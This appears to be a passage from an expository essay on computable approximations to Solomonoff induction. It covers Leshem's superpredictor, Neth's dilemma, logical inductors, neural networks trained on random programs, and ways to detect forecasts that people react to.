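Nobody can run M or the reflective predictor, so actual forecasts require a program that always finishes. Such a program can keep a version of M's guarantee relative to a smaller class of predictors. In *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, Leshem gives the condition that a single program must be able to list the members of the class and compute any member's forecast on any data. The class of predictors that meet a fixed time limit satisfies this condition, as does the class of predictors that can be proved to always finish using Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. The class of all predictors that always finish does not satisfy it, because no program can list exactly its members.

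The diagonal argument shows that no predictor in a reasonably rich class can match all the others, so a predictor that matches them all must come from outside the class.

### Competing with every bounded loop

Leshem uses primitive-recursive predictors. Their programs fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts, so they cannot run forever. This restriction excludes few models of people. Even a program that simulates every cell in someone's body for an hour qualifies, provided that a primitive-recursive formula gives the number of steps in advance.

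Leshem's predictor works through a numbered list of these rivals, called experts:

1. Expert e joins at step e(e+1)/2, so the first five join at steps 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10.
2. Its starting weight is 1/((e+1)(e+2)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on.
3. The forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts of all the experts that have joined.
4. After each bit, experts that forecast it badly lose weight relative to the others. These adjustments get gentler as the sequence grows.

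By step one million, 1,414 experts have joined, so each forecast takes a finite calculation. The loss here is the expected number of wrong guesses by someone who guesses 1 with the forecast probability. On every sequence, the predictor's loss over N steps exceeds that of expert e by at most about

e(e+1)/2 + √N × (ln((e+1)(e+2)) + 0.43).

For expert 100, this allows about 14,700 extra wrong guesses in a million steps, or 1.5 per cent, and 0.1 per cent over a hundred million steps.

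The bound is much weaker for experts far down the list. If the list runs in order of program length, a 20-bit program may be around position one million and would not join until about step 500 billion. By contrast, M's regret relative to the same program is at most 20 bits from the start. We could move promising models of people to the front of the list, but choosing the order is much like choosing a universal machine.

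Leshem shows that the order of the experts can greatly affect the combined predictor's error rate. There is a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive predictor has a long-run error rate of one half. If every second expert on the list is a table that stores a stretch of this sequence, each longer than the last, the combined predictor's error rate falls to zero. With a different order, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate will not end up above one half.

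On more ordinary data, from a computable source whose statistics stay the same over time, the predictor's error rate approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve from the same data. Those data may still leave out information that would improve the predictions. Suppose someone's mood each day is good or bad with equal probability, and they say yes 90 per cent of the time in a good mood and 10 per cent in a bad one. With one question a day, their answers look like coin tosses, so a predictor given only the answers is wrong half the time, while one also given the mood would be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

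### Neth's dilemma

Two common objections to M are that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary and that M is uncomputable. The standard replies are that the forecasts from different machines converge and that programs can approximate M. Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Neth argues that defenders of M cannot rely on both replies, because computable approximations need not converge on the same forecasts.

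Suppose two people approximate M using different machines, and each has time to consider only two hypotheses. Both include the fair coin, but one adds "all zeros" and the other adds "alternate 01". On the sequence 010101..., the first approximation forecasts 1/2 for every bit after the first 1, while the second gives each correct bit a probability that approaches 1. Adding more hypotheses doesn't remove the problem, because every computable approximation gives some computable sequence a probability of zero, and another approximation may give that same sequence a positive probability. Defenders must therefore give up either universal convergence or a predictor that people can use.

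A machine acts on the numbers it computes, so it is hard to see in what sense it holds any other beliefs. This counts against the reply that the approximations are only estimates of M's forecasts, which remain the real ones.

A better reply is to keep convergence and give up some universality. If two computable mixtures give positive weight to exactly the same hypotheses, each assigns probability 1 to their forecasts converging, however much their weights differ. People could therefore agree on a large class, such as the primitive-recursive predictors, without agreeing on the weights. Restricting the class adds an assumption that M was meant to avoid, and early forecasts would still depend on the weights. But the assumption excludes very little when the aim is to forecast a person's answers. I think the dilemma is decisive only against someone who claims that a program that runs has M's full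 guarantee.

### Prices for unproved statements

A predictor that has to forecast other programs may not have time to run them. It is then uncertain about answers that are already fixed, just as someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π is uncertain whether it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires us to be as sure of a theorem as of the axioms that imply it.

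*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each statement, and a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs. A trader is a polynomial-time strategy for buying and selling shares, meaning that the work of computing its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

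For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most about five dollars and then gains 50 cents a day forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that sets prices no trader can exploit. It simulates a growing collection of traders, keeps each within a budget, and combines them into one. The traders' orders must change continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that prices exist at which the combined trader cannot profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the combined trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, or at most one dollar in total.

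A logical inductor learns what its own probabilities are. Suppose that each day it assigns a probability to the claim that its current probability for some new statement lies between 0.6 and 0.7. If a fast program can generate the statements, the inductor eventually gives the right answer a probability close to 1, except when the statement's probability is extremely close to 0.6 or 0.7. Its probability for a statement also comes to match its estimate of the probability it will assign later. With unlimited computing time, its probabilities would dominate M's.

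A statement can also be about its own probability, such as "today's price for this statement is below 80 cents". At 70 cents the statement is true, so traders should buy it, and at 90 cents it is false, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that with a new statement of this kind each day, the price approaches 80 cents. It may be slightly below 80 cents on some days, which makes the statement true, and at or just above 80 cents on others, which makes it false. The proportion of true statements keeps returning close to 80 per cent, and no trader can find a pattern to exploit, because traders cannot react sharply to tiny differences in price.

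With a threshold of 50 cents, the statement poses the same problem as the mayor, who says yes only when the board shows a probability below one half. A reflective oracle would answer at random here, but the inductor's price comes from an ordinary calculation, so anyone with enough computing power to repeat it can find out whether the statement is true.

This also shows why a logical inductor's prices can't be computed in polynomial time. If they could, a trader could compute them too, find out which of these statements were true, and bet on those. Like Leshem's predictor, the inductor is outside the class it competes with.

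Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently. Its guarantees hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long they take to apply, so a user would have no reason to trust its prediction about a particular person next Tuesday.

### Networks trained on random programs

Training a neural network to imitate M is more practical. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran programs of limited length and running time on universal machines, and trained networks to predict the output. They concluded that such data can teach a network general prediction strategies.

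The earlier toy mixture shows why this can work. Its weights for the fair coin, "all zeros" and "alternate 01" are in the ratio 4:2:1. Suppose we generate 112 training sequences in these proportions, so that 64 come from the coin, 32 from "all zeros" and 16 from the alternating rule. All 16 alternating sequences and about four of the coin sequences begin with 0101, and about 18 of these 20 continue with a 0. To minimise its log loss, a network must therefore forecast a 0 with probability 0.9 after 0101, as Bayes's rule does, and it can learn this from the sequences without being given the weights.

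*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) applies the comparison with M to language models. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes it. The paper argues that a network may be able to represent any algorithm, but what it learns depends on the assumptions built into its design and its training data. More computing power can fit the same data more closely without producing a mixture over all programs. In the toy example, a network trained without alternating sequences would have no basis for predicting one. This seems a valid objection to claiming M's guarantee for language models, but it doesn't show that they forecast people badly, which experiments like those on Centaur can test.

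### What a near miss can cost

Even with the right training data, a network will match the ideal mixture only approximately. Li and Teng study how much this matters, measuring the gap as the network's expected extra log loss, summed over a whole sequence drawn from the mixture. A gap of η bits adds at most 0.69η to the total squared error, on a weighted average over all sources. But on a single source with weight w, the added error can be on the order of η/w.

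For example, a network could copy the mixture perfectly except after one rare opening string, where it forecasts 1/2 for each of the next ten million bits. If the mixture gives that opening a probability of one in a billion, the gap is only about 0.01 bits. Yet for a person whose record begins that way, all ten million forecasts are uninformative. Openings this improbable are ordinary, because if the mixture loses half a bit per answer, any particular record of 60 answers has a probability of about one in a billion. This is a worst case, and training may never produce such a network, but a good average score cannot rule it out.

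Extra training on the cases that matter reduces the danger. Suppose the gap is 0.01 bits and records of human judgements make up one millionth of the training data. Under Li and Teng's bound, the total squared error on those records can exceed that of an ideal predictor for them by up to about 7,600 on average. If the records make up 1 per cent of the data, with the same gap, the bound falls to about 9.

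Their result also bears on Neth's dilemma. If someone trains a network on one universal machine's mixture and tests it on another's, the bound on the average extra error includes a term proportional to 4^c η, where c is the largest difference between the two machines' program lengths. In that term, a ten-bit difference multiplies the gap η by about a million.

All of this applies only to records of limited length. If the gap between a predictor and the ideal stayed finite over infinite sequences, the predictor's total error would be finite on every computable source. No computable predictor can achieve that, because for each one there is a computable sequence on which its errors never fade. The gap between any predictor that can be run and the ideal is therefore infinite in the long run.

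### Whether M is a useful target

Solomonoff thought that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods, which would limit the length and running time of the programs they consider and raise those limits as computers improve. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives much guidance. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which it counts as an approximation to M, so we can't judge how good a predictor is from the fact that it approximates M. Approximations also lack M's universal guarantee. Sterkenburg therefore thinks the theory offers designers little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and that they would do better to examine the assumptions behind their methods.

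Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, keep M's preference for short rules that fit the data but weight the rules very differently. They asked GPT-4 for six possible rules for each of a set of small visual puzzles, then scored each rule by multiplying its brevity by its accuracy on the examples. Brevity falls linearly from 1 for the shortest rule to 0 for the longest. If the rules have 20, 40 and 60 words or word fragments, their brevity scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the longest gets no weight even if it fits perfectly. Under M's weighting, even at only one bit per word or fragment, the shortest would start with about a million times the weight of the middle one, and the longest would still have some weight. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't universal and that no scoring can recover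 a rule the language model didn't propose.

I think Sterkenburg is right that resemblance to M is no evidence of quality. The claim that a predictor resembles M does become more specific if someone names the machine, the limits and the size of the gap in advance, though nobody can compute the gap for M itself. M has also been a good source of ideas, such as training on random programs, which researchers can test on their own merits. For someone choosing a system to forecast a person's answers, its measured log loss on similar people and questions is far more useful than an argument that it approximates M.

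### Recognising a self-reference problem

When a real predictor keeps failing, the cause may be noise or missing data rather than people's reactions to its forecasts. To find out, we can add a second predictor that takes each published forecast as input, and keep its own predictions secret. It should soon outperform the first if people are reacting to the forecasts, but will do no better if the answers are merely noisy.

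The test can be short. Suppose we write down the rule "the mayor will do the opposite of the board" before collecting any data. If the mayor's decisions were fair coin tosses, the rule would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

The second predictor might also win because the first is badly calibrated, for instance by always overestimating the chance of a yes. Hiding the forecast on randomly chosen days separates the two explanations. A correction for poor calibration should work equally well on those days, but the rule "do the opposite of the board" cannot be applied when the board is blank.

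Another clue may be that the forecasts gather around one number, as the inductor's price does at 80 cents, with the outcome depending on which side of that number the published figure falls. Running a version of the predictor with more computing power gives a further check. The stronger version may forecast the old record easily when nobody sees its forecasts, but fail as soon as they are posted on the board in place of the original's.

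None of these signs appears when a forecast makes itself true, as with the run on the bank, because a second predictor can then improve on it hardly at all. The problem can be detected only from the hidden forecasts, if banks with the same 99 per cent forecast stay open when it is kept private.
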